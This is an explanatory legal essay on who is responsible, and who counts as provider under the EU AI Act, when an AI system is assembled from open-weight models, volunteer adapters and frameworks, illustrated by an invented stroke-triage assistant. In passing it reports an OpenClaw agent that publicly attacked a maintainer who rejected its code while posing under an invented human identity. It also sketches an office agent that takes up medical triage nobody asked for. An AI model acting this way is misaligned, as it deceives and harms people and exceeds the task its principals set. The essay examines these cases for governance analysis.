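# Legal responsibility for AI systems built by many contributors and sold by no vendor

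## How an AI system can have many contributors and no vendor

An AI system here means a model together with the software that makes it usable. Many AI systems come from a vendor, a single company that supplies the whole system under its own name and is responsible for it. Others have no vendor because someone downloads a model that a company has published, adds code that volunteers maintain, trains the model a little further on text from the web and puts the result to use. The person or organisation that combines parts made by others into a working system is the integrator. An integrator can be a hospital, a small firm or a hobbyist, and may never have had contact with the people who made the parts.

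The usual starting point is an open-weight model, whose trained numerical values (the weights) anyone can download and run. Hugging Face, the main public repository for such models, hosted more than 200,000 that generate text in mid-2025 (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). People who download a model often fine-tune it, which means training it further on extra data to change what it does.

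Weights are only one part of an AI system. *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, divides AI into eight components: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (standing instructions to the model), operational control and records, the application, and the people involved. Different parties control different components, and each component can be more or less open. An integrator can therefore build a system entirely from free downloads without knowing what data the model was trained on.

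### An invented example

In this invented example, a telephone triage assistant answers patients' calls, asks about symptoms and ranks callers by urgency. It uses an open-weight model that a company outside the EU trained with 3×10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations by a computer). An anonymous volunteer published an adapter, a small set of extra weights that shifts the model towards medical conversation. Volunteers who have never formed a legal entity wrote the agent framework, the code that lets the model ask follow-up questions, look up records and book appointments. The integrator fine-tunes the model on posts that somebody scraped from medical forums, using 2×10²¹ FLOP, about 1/1,500 of the computation used in the original training.

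A caller describes the signs of a stroke, and the assistant ranks the call as non-urgent. Treatment comes too late, and the loss is €900,000.

The case has three versions, which differ in who put the parts together and for whom:

- **Version A.** A group of clinics builds the assistant for its own use.
- **Version B.** A firm with 20 employees builds the assistant and sells it to clinics.
- **Version C.** A private person runs the assistant at home, from a build that members of an online community assembled, fine-tuned and published.

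### What each contributor controls and can know

| Part | Who is behind it | What they decide | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Company outside the EU | Training, testing, documentation, whether to publish | Who downloads the weights and what they change |
| Adapter | Anonymous volunteer | The extra training and the description that goes with it | How safe the base model is; who uses the adapter, and for what |
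| Agent framework | Volunteers with no legal entity | The code, its default permissions, the response to bug reports | Which model and which tools an integrator will attach |
| Forum posts | Whoever scraped them | Which posts to collect and how to clean them | Which models will learn from them |
| Hosting | A public repository | What to display about a file's origin, which files to check or restrict | What happens to a file after download |
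| Fine-tuning and assembly | The integrator | Which parts to use, what the assistant may do, when a person must approve | How the makers of the other parts worked |
| Deployment | Clinic group, buying clinic or private person | Whether to rely on the assistant, and for which callers | The inside of almost every part |

The company that trained the base model knows more about it than anyone downstream, but it gives up most of its control by publishing the weights, because nobody can recall a published model. Licence terms are a weak substitute for that control. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta's open-weight models, which were allegedly put to Chinese military uses that the licence forbade.

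Someone who makes an adapter builds on a stranger's model and releases the result for other strangers to use. Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026), in *Policy or Community?*, interviewed 19 people who retrain published models and release the results, 17 of them as a hobby beside a full-time job. Seven doubted that they could call their own models safe, chiefly because they did not know how responsibility would be divided between the base model and later users. Some tested other people's models with a few prompts before building on them. After releasing a model, they learned of misuse only if somebody reported it. All of them made image generators, so the study is indirect evidence about medical adapters, but a volunteer who adapts a triage model would have the same limited knowledge of the base model and of how people use the result.

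OpenClaw is an open-source framework for running AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe et al., 2026) traces its supply chain through framework developers, model providers, plugin authors, platforms and the individuals who run the agents. The licence that connects them disclaims liability at every stage. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library, then wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer who rejected it. The agent had an invented human identity on several sites, and for over a week nobody could identify the person running it.

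Only the integrator can watch the finished assistant take a call, and it sees only the assistant's outward behaviour. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why an organisation at the end of the chain may miss risks that others built in. Suppliers may withhold what they know, most likely for commercial confidentiality. A supplier may not know that it has created a risk. And some risks arise only when the parts are combined. Suppose the volunteer's adapter makes the model ask one thing at a time, which callers find easier, and the framework ends every call after ten questions. Each choice is sensible, but together they can end the call before the assistant has asked whether one arm feels weak.

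Research that Özcan and colleagues cite found that users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training through small, seemingly harmless fine-tuning, and that standard evaluations often miss the damage. The clinic group in version A could fine-tune on forum posts, get good scores on the usual tests and still have a worse assistant. The integrator's share of the computing, one part in 1,500, is therefore a poor measure of its influence on what went wrong.

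### Showing safety before use, paying after harm

Lawyers ask two separate questions about a system like this: who must show, before anyone uses it, that it is safe enough, and who pays if it hurts somebody.

In the EU, the duty to show safety comes mainly from the AI Act, which regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. A general-purpose model, such as the base model in the example, can do many different tasks and be built into many systems. The strictest duties concern high-risk AI systems, which are those intended for purposes, or built into products, that the Act lists as needing the strongest safeguards. Before such a system reaches the market, the provider or an outside body must check that it meets the legal requirements, a process called a conformity assessment. Under the definition that the EU AI Act's *Recital 84* draws on, the provider is whoever develops a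 system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under their own name, paid or free. Others in the chain can become the provider under certain conditions, and open-source exemptions lift some duties from some contributors.

The EU AI Act (2024) has a separate term, deployer, for anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority. The clinics in versions A and B are deployers, but the private person in version C is not, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

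Compensation follows different rules. Under EU product liability law, liability falls mainly on the manufacturer, meaning anyone who makes a product or puts their name on it, including someone who makes it for their own use. This liability is strict, so a victim who proves that a defect caused the harm need not prove that anyone was careless. A firm may therefore owe the stroke patient money even if it carried out every required check. If it skipped the checks but hurt nobody, it may be fined but owes no compensation.

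Moral philosophy has a similar distinction. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Laufer and colleagues distinguish being accountable, which means answering for a harm one is to blame for, from being liable, which means compensating the victim. The two usually go together. When nobody can work out who is to blame, the harm starts to look like an accident and the victim bears the loss.

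### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this difficulty in a 1980 article, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, as the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to a modern state's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. Two common answers are to blame whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought that both distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask what each person had caused and willed.

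In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson argued that a person is individually responsible for an outcome if their act or omission was a cause of it and they did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. When these tests are applied with care, more people meet them than one might expect. There may be no answer to who caused an oil spill, but several people may have failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. Ignorance is also a narrower excuse than it seems, since competent officials should anticipate common patterns of fault even if they could not foresee the particular mistake.

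Both points apply to the triage assistant. No contributor caused the stroke patient's loss alone, but it is fairly easy to identify who failed to test the finished assistant on a set of stroke calls. An integrator who trains a medical system on forum posts can hardly claim to be surprised when some of the posts are wrong.

Thompson also saw that the harm may be greater than the total blame that individuals bear for what they did.

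Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem to computing in 1996. She was concerned that the most visible cause of a mishap is often far from the decision that mattered. Cooper and colleagues, Nissenbaum among them, describe four levels at which this happens. First, no single person in the institutions that produce software is responsible for every development decision. Second, separate groups within those institutions write separate modules and borrow code from outside. Third, the finished system depends on other systems, which may be unreliable. Fourth, the software runs on hardware, and after a failure it can be hard to tell whether the code, the machine or the connection between them was at fault.

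Reusing a machine learning model adds contributors, because many people made the model itself. The triage assistant depends on choices made by the model company's staff, the adapter's author, the framework's volunteers and the people who wrote the forum posts.

Thompson was writing about governments and companies, and much of Nissenbaum's analysis concerns software made inside institutions. Such organizations have someone at the top who can be told to fix problems. The contributors to the triage assistant have no common employer and no contracts with one another, and one contributor's name is unknown. Thompson's remedy was to appoint overseers in advance, so that if the structure fails again "we will know whom to blame". In an assembled AI system, no contributor has the authority to appoint overseers.

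### Why product law names one party

EU product law makes the manufacturer responsible for a product's compliance. The European Union's *General product compliance* page defines a manufacturer as a person or company that makes a product, or has one designed or made, and places it on the market under its own name or trade mark. Before the product goes on sale, the manufacturer must identify the applicable requirements, carry out the conformity assessment and write the technical documentation. It can hire others to design and produce the product, but under the European Union's *Conformity assessment* guidance it remains responsible for ensuring that the assessment takes place.

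Recital 79 of the EU AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, likewise states that one specific person or organisation, the provider, takes responsibility for putting a high-risk system on the market or into service, whether or not that party designed or developed it.

Naming one responsible party in advance has practical advantages over carefully dividing the blame. A regulator knows where to send questions, someone can organise a recall, and one party has a reason to test how the parts behave together, which none of the individual makers has. The drawback is that the named party answers for work it did not do and may not understand. Another recital of the EU AI Act is meant to reduce this problem. Under it, those who supply tools, components or services for a high-risk system should give its provider the necessary information and technical help by written agreement. That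 works for an established supplier with a legal department, but the volunteer who made the adapter has signed nothing, and the integrator would not know whom to ask.

### Should responsibility follow control?

Another approach would divide responsibility the same way as the work. It starts from the ordinary moral idea, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, that it makes no sense to blame someone for an accident if they had no control over the events leading up to it. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source publishing system Drupal, applied this idea to open-weight models in a 2026 essay, *Responsibility follows control*.

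Buytaert observes that people, at different points, decide what data a model can reach, which tools it can use and whether it may act without approval, and that these decisions determine whether harm is possible. He argues that each person should therefore answer for the decisions they controlled. Model developers would answer for testing and release, distributors for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. Drupal already works roughly like this. If someone runs a fraudulent website on Drupal, the site's owner is responsible and the project is not, but the project does answer for how it handles reports of security flaws.

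The appeal for open-source work is that a volunteer can publish code without taking on the risks of every stranger who uses it. In the triage case, a large share of the responsibility would fall on the integrator, who could have required a nurse to review every non-urgent ranking. Buytaert, who is "firmly in the open-weights camp", concedes the main difficulty, that open weights split control among several actors and so make it harder to say who is responsible.

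People can control a part without knowing what it will do when combined with others, and ignorance is one of the excuses Thompson describes. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) draws on interviews with engineers, which suggest that people take responsibility for the components they directly control and may ignore harms elsewhere in the chain. Few records pass between the links, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another. In the ten-question call, the adapter's author and the framework's volunteers can each show that their part worked as described. If makers are responsible only for their own parts, neither answers for a fault that arose from how the parts interacted.

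Nguyen and colleagues argue that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions cannot produce accountability, however much effort people make, unless the arrangement changes. They found 17 of their 20 warning conditions in OpenClaw, but this single case illustrates their claim more than it tests it, because they wrote the checklist themselves and relied on three public sources. Cooper and colleagues are more hopeful, and regard tracing harm back through reused models as a technical challenge that people can address.

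I think the objection weakens the control principle without defeating it, because the integrator controls how the parts are combined. The integrator chose to use this adapter with that framework, and could have tested them together before any patient called.

Cooper and colleagues would add strict liability for whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, so that this party, rather than the victim, bears the "bad luck" of an untraceable fault.

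In version A that party is the clinic group, and in version B it is the firm, although a company of 20 people may struggle to pay for a €900,000 loss even if it was well placed to prevent it. Version C is harder because the people who combined the parts are members of an online community and may be difficult to find. The person at home could have switched the assistant off at any moment, but knew less about it than anyone else involved.

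## Who counts as provider of the finished system under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, the provider is not necessarily whoever was best placed to prevent the harm. What matters is who developed the system, whose name it carries, what it is for and what other people did to it afterwards. An integrator can find out where it stands by working through five questions:

1. Is there an AI system, or only a part of one?
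2. Has anyone placed the system on the EU market or put it into service, including for their own use?
3. Is its intended purpose high-risk?
4. Under whose name did it go on sale or into use?
5. Has someone since put another name on it, substantially modified it or changed its purpose?

If the answer to the third question is no, the system still has a provider, who escapes the high-risk duties.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has been in force since 27 July. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads the high-risk rules. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with authority. Secure Privacy's *EU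 AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a vendor's guide, reports that the Commission intended to adopt a final version by the end of the year. By early December there was no sign of that version, or of the separate guidelines the Commission is preparing on responsibilities along the supply chain and on which changes to a system count as substantial.

### From loose parts to a system in use

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The triage assistant easily fits this definition. Most of its parts do not, since the base model and the adapter lack software and the agent framework lacks a model. The integrator may therefore have been the first in the chain to make an AI system, by joining the parts together.

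*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE (the Centre on Regulation in Europe), describes the two events that bring a system under the Act. Placing it on the market means supplying it for the first time, whether paid or free, for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. Putting it into service means supplying it to a deployer for first use, or starting to use it oneself, for its intended purpose. An organisation can therefore be the provider of a tool it never offers to anyone else.

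The Act exempts research, development and testing before a system reaches the market or goes into service. This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, such as a clinic's trial run with real callers. High-risk systems can be tested in those conditions through a regulated route, which requires a testing plan, registration, supervision by the authorities and the informed consent of the people involved. That consent would be difficult to obtain from someone phoning about a possible stroke.

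### The purpose that the provider writes down

The intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind, as stated in the instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the EU product laws listed in Annex I of the Act and needs an outside conformity assessment. It can also be high-risk because its purpose appears in Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas such as employment, education and essential services.

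Point 5(d) of Annex III covers software that evaluates emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or triages emergency patients. The European Commission's draft takes its idea of an emergency call from telecoms law, where such calls go to an answering point that the state runs or recognises. A clinic's own phone line is probably not such an answering point. The triage category fits the assistant much better. The Commission's examples include software that prioritises patients in an emergency department and a chatbot that judges the severity of mental health crises from messages. Software that only schedules appointments is not covered. A provider could still argue that an ordinary clinic line is not emergency healthcare, but that argument is weak if the system has to decide whether a caller with stroke symptoms can wait.

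Article 6(3) lets providers exempt an Annex III system if it does no more than one of four limited tasks: carrying out a narrow procedural step, improving work a person has already finished, spotting deviations from past decisions, or preparing for an assessment. Providers judge for themselves whether a system qualifies. The triage assistant does not, because the Commission regards ranking as more than a procedural task and a specific evaluation of a case as more than preparation. The exemption also excludes any system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their health.

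Having a nurse check every non-urgent ranking would not take the assistant off the high-risk list either. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and one of the Commission's high-risk examples is a system that only alerts a human call-taker when a queued call seems life-threatening.

DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that organisations regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are automatically high-risk. Under the Commission's draft, the answer depends on how the provider presents them. If the provider describes a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's purpose will include those uses, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service does not help if the marketing promotes the excluded use. For example, the firm in version B could not avoid the high-risk classification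 by calling its product "a general phone assistant" if its brochure showed a caller clutching his chest.

### Systems split into modules

An integrator could build the assistant as a chain of four small programs that in turn transcribe the call, pick out symptoms, give a score and order the queue. Some of these are harmless on their own, and the Commission places a tool that only transcribes emergency calls outside the high-risk list.

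The Commission's draft guidelines prevent this way of avoiding the rules by treating several AI systems as one when they form a larger system and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. A module that could claim the Article 6(3) exemption on its own cannot claim it as part of such a combination. The same applies to agents that work through linked actions, if the actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. Wesley Horion, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Guidelines support providers with 'high-risk' AI self-assessments*, thinks this effectively rules out artificial segmentation.

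The Commission's draft guidelines leave functions out of the high-risk classification if they are genuinely separable and do not feed the decision. A program that texts appointment reminders to patients could remain outside even if the clinic bought it together with the triage assistant. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) therefore goes a little too far in reading the draft as making an entire system high-risk as soon as one module has a listed use.

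The modular rule determines how much of the assembly counts as one system, but the ordinary definition of provider still determines who provides that system. The volunteer who wrote the transcription code did not put the combined assistant into service and does not become its provider just because someone else's combination is high-risk.

### Medical device law and the starting dates

The Commission's examples of triage software in Annex III are limited to software that performs no clinical assessment or diagnosis. An assistant that asks callers about their symptoms and decides how urgent each case is comes close to clinical assessment, so it may well be a medical device too. Osborne Clarke takes a similar view of software that gives clinical guidance for the benefit of individual patients.

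If the assistant is a medical device, it may need assessment by a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a state. EU medical device law requires this for all devices above the lowest-risk class and for some within it. Software that decides whether a suspected stroke can wait is unlikely to be in the lowest-risk class. A device that needs a notified body is also high-risk under the AI Act's product route.

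The route affects the starting date. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus postponed these dates from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively. If the stroke patient had called in December 2026, no one would yet have owed the high-risk duties, though medical device law would already have applied.

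The deadline is less clear for a triage assistant that is also a medical device. Osborne Clarke reads the draft as applying both routes at once, which would make the deadline December 2027. But the Commission also writes that triage systems fall under Annex III if they are *not* medical devices, which suggests that only the product route applies to such devices and that the deadline is August 2028. Until the Commission clarifies this, an integrator should plan for the earlier date.

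A transitional rule exempts systems already in use, unless their design later changes significantly. The Commission's draft gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off, but the draft predates the Omnibus's entry into force, so the date needs checking against the amended text. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The Omnibus may also reduce the double burden. According to Recital 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission can lift particular AI Act duties where product law already protects people equally well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones. The Omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude software used solely for convenience or efficiency, but software whose failure would endanger health still counts. Describing the triage assistant as a way to shorten phone queues would therefore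 do little to keep it outside the definition.

### A new name, a new purpose or a substantial change

A clinic that hires a freelancer to connect the parts is still the provider of the assistant it runs under its own name, because the definition covers anyone who has a system developed.

The provider can change later. Article 25(1), whose current wording is on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, gives three circumstances in which a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties:

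- **Rebranding.** They put their name or trade mark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
- **Substantial modification.** They substantially modify such a system and it remains high-risk.
- **Change of purpose.** They change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, and it becomes high-risk.

A system's purpose can change without any technical work. Suppose a clinic buys an assistant that only books appointments, then adds a standing instruction to put the sickest callers first. The clinic is now probably the provider of a triage system, even though it has not changed the weights or the code.

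A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee in the first conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. *Recital 128* gives changes of operating system and software architecture as examples. The law treats a substantially modified system as a new system that needs a new assessment. Schnurr points out that EU product guidance does not require repeating tests on aspects that the change did not affect. Changes in a system that keeps learning are not substantial modifications if the provider planned and documented them in the first assessment.

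It can be hard to tell when changes to a system make the buyer its provider, as CERRE's recruitment case shows. A retailer buys a high-risk system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department then uses the system to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records that were not in its training data, and adds a feature that recommends candidates from video recordings. Schnurr thinks these changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate them, which would make the retailer the provider.

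Schnurr then removes most of the changes and looks at smaller ones:

- The retailer uses the same system for every job that it advertises.
- It retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications, and accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, through settings that the vendor supplied.
- The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one, and accuracy changes significantly.

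It is not yet clear when a customer who retrains an AI system or uses it for a new job becomes its provider. The answer depends on what the first conformity assessment covered, and the vendor writes that assessment. If it covers all kinds of jobs and regular retraining, the customer can do those things without becoming a provider, but under a narrower assessment the same actions could make the customer one. A clinic that buys an assistant from a vendor should therefore check that the assessment allows for fine-tuning before it fine-tunes the assistant on its own call recordings.

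Many small updates could also add up to a different system without any one of them being substantial. Schnurr suggests periodically checking the accumulated changes, but concedes this would create more work for providers.

### What the original provider must hand over

When Article 25(1) makes someone else the provider, Article 25(2) ends the original provider's responsibility for "that specific AI system". The original provider must still cooperate closely with the new provider. Since the Omnibus, the text has specified that this cooperation includes, where relevant, technical documentation good enough to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access, for example for testing.

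An exception applies when the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The exception's wording is unfortunate because it begins "This paragraph shall not apply", and the paragraph also contains the sentence that releases the original provider from its status. Read literally, a company that forbade high-risk uses would remain a provider of a high-risk version made by a customer, though it would have been released if it had forbidden nothing.

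That result is perverse, and the better reading is that the exception removes only the duty to cooperate. The sentence gives just one consequence, that the original provider "therefore does not fall under the obligation to cooperate" and hand over documents. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 86*, a law firm's copy of the official explanatory text, supports this reading. In it, the express exclusion affects only whether a *former* provider must help, which implies that the provider has already lost its status. Schnurr also describes the exception as a waiver of cooperation duties. However, a recital cannot override an article, and the Court of Justice would make the final decision. On either reading, Article 25(1) makes the customer who made the change a provider.

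Schnurr also finds it unclear where and in what form a company must state the restriction to qualify for the exception, and whether it must add technical safeguards. A company that opts out this way may still have to provide information as a component supplier under Article 25(4), which has no matching opt-out.

A more basic problem for an assembled system is that Article 25(2) binds whoever first supplied an AI *system*. If the base model, the adapter and the framework were not systems, the integrator is the first provider, and Article 25(2) gives it no earlier provider to ask about failure modes.

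### Where the test gives no clear answer

In another of CERRE's cases, a hospital connects four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and System C uses it to decide how sensitive the ward's alarms should be. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds. The vendor of System A then releases an update, under a plan it had declared in advance, that makes the system's estimates more accurate for elderly patients.

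On its own, the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the scores B and C now receive mean something slightly different from those their makers tested them on, and C may miss patients who are getting worse, though nobody has altered it. Schnurr concludes that it is not obvious where to locate the modification, or how to divide responsibility between the vendors and the hospital that connected their systems.

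Under the Commission's modular rule, the linked systems could count as one system if they jointly influence decisions about a patient. The hospital that configured the chain would then be the natural candidate for provider, since it could at least have tested the chain after the update. But the draft guidelines only classify systems as high-risk or not and do not determine who the provider is, and a hospital would not expect to become the provider of a new system by connecting four certified products.

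**General assistants.** A company that turns a general-purpose system into a tool for filtering and ranking CVs has clearly changed the system's purpose and becomes the provider. Schnurr contrasts this with a company that licenses a general assistant for all its employees. HR staff still rank candidates by hand, but they ask the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and experience. In a similar case, university teachers use an assistant to draft exam questions and model answers, then grade the students' work themselves.

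Under the Commission's draft, if the vendor marketed its assistant for every purpose without clearly excluding recruitment, the assistant was arguably high-risk from the start. The vendor is then its provider and the company is only a deployer, because the change-of-purpose rule covers only systems that were not already high-risk. If the vendor did exclude recruitment, the company risks becoming the provider. Summaries might count as preparation, but systematic comparisons of candidates look like evaluation, and probably like profiling. A clear exclusion therefore keeps the vendor's assistant out of the high-risk category and removes the vendor's duty to help a customer who makes it high-risk anyway.

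Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. The paper appeared in a series that received support or input from CERRE's corporate members, including Microsoft, which sells such an assistant. The concern is still reasonable, because a company could become a provider without any manager having decided to use AI in recruitment.

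The test works worst when an agent's purpose emerges from its own actions. Suppose a clinic gives a general office agent access to its inbox and asks it to clear the backlog. The agent starts answering messages in order of how ill the senders sound, which is triage. The vendor had clearly excluded medical uses, and the clinic never asked for triage.

Article 25(1) applies here only if somebody has modified the intended purpose, which is whatever the provider specified. Schnurr concludes that the rule is "not well-suited" to agents that enter a high-risk area on their own. The Commission's modular rule does not help, because it covers linked actions only when they serve an *intended* high-risk purpose. Its rule on broadly marketed systems would make the vendor responsible if the vendor had not excluded any uses, but this vendor did. On a strict reading, the triage system running in the clinic's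 inbox therefore has no provider.

Schnurr asks for guidance on how to divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the organisation in whose environment it acts, but does not propose a division. One sensible approach would be to treat the clinic as having chosen the purpose once its staff notice the ordering and rely on it. That would not cover the period before anyone notices, when a patient whose message the agent had put last could come to harm.

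### The triage assistant in its three versions

| Question | A: clinics build it for themselves | B: firm sells it to clinics | C: person at home uses a community's build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it on the market or in service? | In service, for own use | On the market | Doubtful, if the community has no commercial activity |
| Is the purpose high-risk? | Yes, emergency triage | Yes, emergency triage | Yes, if the community presents it as a triage tool |
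| Whose name is on it? | The clinic group's | The firm's | A project name, perhaps with no legal entity behind it |
| Who is the provider? | The clinic group, which is also the deployer | The firm, unless a clinic takes over under Article 25(1) | Possibly the community's members, possibly nobody |

In version A, the group would have a weak argument that an internal tool has no brand and so does not carry its name. That reading would make the words "own use" in the definition of putting into service almost meaningless, and the assistant answers the phone on the group's behalf. A more practical difficulty is that a "group" may consist of several legal entities. Before a regulator has to work it out, they should agree in writing which of them develops the assistant and puts it into service.

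In version B, the firm is the provider even though it made very little of what it sells. A clinic that buys the assistant can easily become the provider instead, for instance by putting its own name on it. If the clinic wants to rename the assistant without taking on the provider's duties, the contract should leave those duties with the firm.

In version C, the person at home is neither provider nor deployer, so the remaining candidates are the community members who developed the assistant. Whether they are providers depends largely on whether publishing the build was part of a commercial activity. If it was, the community itself might count as a provider, since the Act's definition includes any "other body" as well as individuals, but a regulator would still need a name and an address to contact.

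If a clinic downloaded the same build and used it unchanged on patients, the clinic would be a deployer, and it would be hard to argue that the clinic had developed the assistant. If the community had never placed the build on the market, this high-risk system might have no provider. The clinic would be wise to assess the assistant as if the clinic were the provider.

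## When releasing or fine-tuning a model makes someone its provider

The clinic group in version A and the firm in version B are providers of the triage system. Who provides the general-purpose model inside it is a separate question, covered by its own chapter of the AI Act, with its own application dates and supervisor, the European Commission's AI Office. The answer matters to an integrator because a model's provider must document how the model was developed, and someone who has only downloaded the weights usually does not know that.

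### What a model provider has to do

The European Commission lists the duties that come with a general-purpose model:

- Keep technical documentation of the model and its development, and give it to the AI Office on request.
- Give integrators enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content.
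- Appoint a representative in the EU before releasing the model there, if the provider is based elsewhere.

Some of these duties fall away for open-source releases that meet conditions on licence and payment.

Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, the most advanced models, which could cause damage across the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties still apply if the provider publishes the weights openly.

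The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Act itself sets no figure. Training a model with one billion parameters (its individual weights) on a large amount of data takes roughly that much compute. The threshold is only indicative, and the Commission would exclude a model above it that can only transcribe speech. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from the end of July, still gives 10²³ as the threshold. The guidelines do not bind model providers or the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

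The base model in the triage example used 3×10²⁴ FLOP. That is thirty times the lower figure and under a third of the higher one, so it is a general-purpose model without presumed systemic risk.

### Who provides a released model

A company that develops a model and uploads it to a public repository is its provider, and the repository's host is not. Under the guidelines, first uploading a model for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market, as does using it in-house for a process that is essential to a service for others. A clinic group that trained its own general-purpose model for such a process could therefore not avoid a provider's duties by keeping the weights private.

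The provider is harder to identify when a group develops the model. If a collaborative or consortium has various people develop a model for it and then releases the result, the Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, but depending on the case it may be the collaborative itself. A research consortium led by a university has an obvious coordinator. In an online community, one member may own the repository account, another may decide what goes into each release, and a third may pay for the computing. The guidelines give no method for choosing between them, and few volunteers will offer to take on a role that can bring fines.

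A hobby community may not be a provider, because supplying a model, like supplying a system, counts as placing it on the market only in the course of a commercial activity. The Commission's example of an upload to a repository does not repeat this condition, but its examples have to fit the Act's definitions. In version C the community usually does not need this argument, because it only fine-tuned somebody else's model.

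**Models whose developer has excluded the EU.** Suppose the company behind the base model first released it outside the EU, and the firm in version B built it into an assistant for European clinics. The Commission then treats the model as placed on the EU market when the assistant is. The company is normally still the model's provider, but if it has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", the firm becomes the model's provider instead.

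An integrator that takes over an excluded model unchanged seems to owe documentation for the whole model, including training it never saw, because the rule that limits a fine-tuner's duties to its own changes, explained below, covers only those who modify a model. The guidelines also leave open whether a line in a licence excludes Europe clearly enough when anyone there can still download the file. Before building on a model, an integrator should check the licence for territorial limits and choose a different model if it finds any.

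### The one-third test

The Act does not specify when fine-tuning a model makes someone its provider. The Commission considers them the provider only if the fine-tuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Using more than one third of the FLOP that went into training the original model is an indication of such a change.

The test applies only to people who are neither the original developer nor working on its behalf. Any further training by the developer counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much computing it uses. If someone fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, it may be unclear which of them is modifying it, so the Commission looks at who controls the weights. Anyone who has downloaded the weights controls their own copy.

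The Commission set the threshold as a fraction because the computing needed for training grows with both the size of the model and the amount of data. Training on the same forum posts takes ten times as much computing for a model with ten times as many parameters. A single fixed number would therefore have covered small changes to large models and missed large changes to small ones.

The triage assistant's original model was trained with 3×10²⁴ FLOP, so the threshold is one third of that, or 10²⁴ FLOP. The integrator fine-tuned it with 2×10²¹ FLOP, which is about 0.07% of the original training compute and 1/500 of the threshold, so the integrator is not a provider of the model. At the chip speed and utilisation in one of the Commission's calculations, eight high-end chips would finish this fine-tuning in about six days and would need about eight years to reach the threshold.

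### When the original figure is unknown

Many developers do not publish how much computing they used. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold:

- one third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3×10²⁴) if the original model has systemic risk;
- one third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3×10²²) for any other general-purpose model.

Suppose the integrator later trains the triage model on much more medical text, using 5×10²² FLOP. The third row of the table shows a very large training run for comparison.

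| Computing for the modification | Share of the original training | Original figure known: above 10²⁴? | Original figure unknown: above 3.3×10²²? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×10²¹ FLOP | 0.07% | No | No |
| 5×10²² FLOP | 1.7% | No | Yes |
| 1.2×10²⁴ FLOP | 40% | Yes | Yes |

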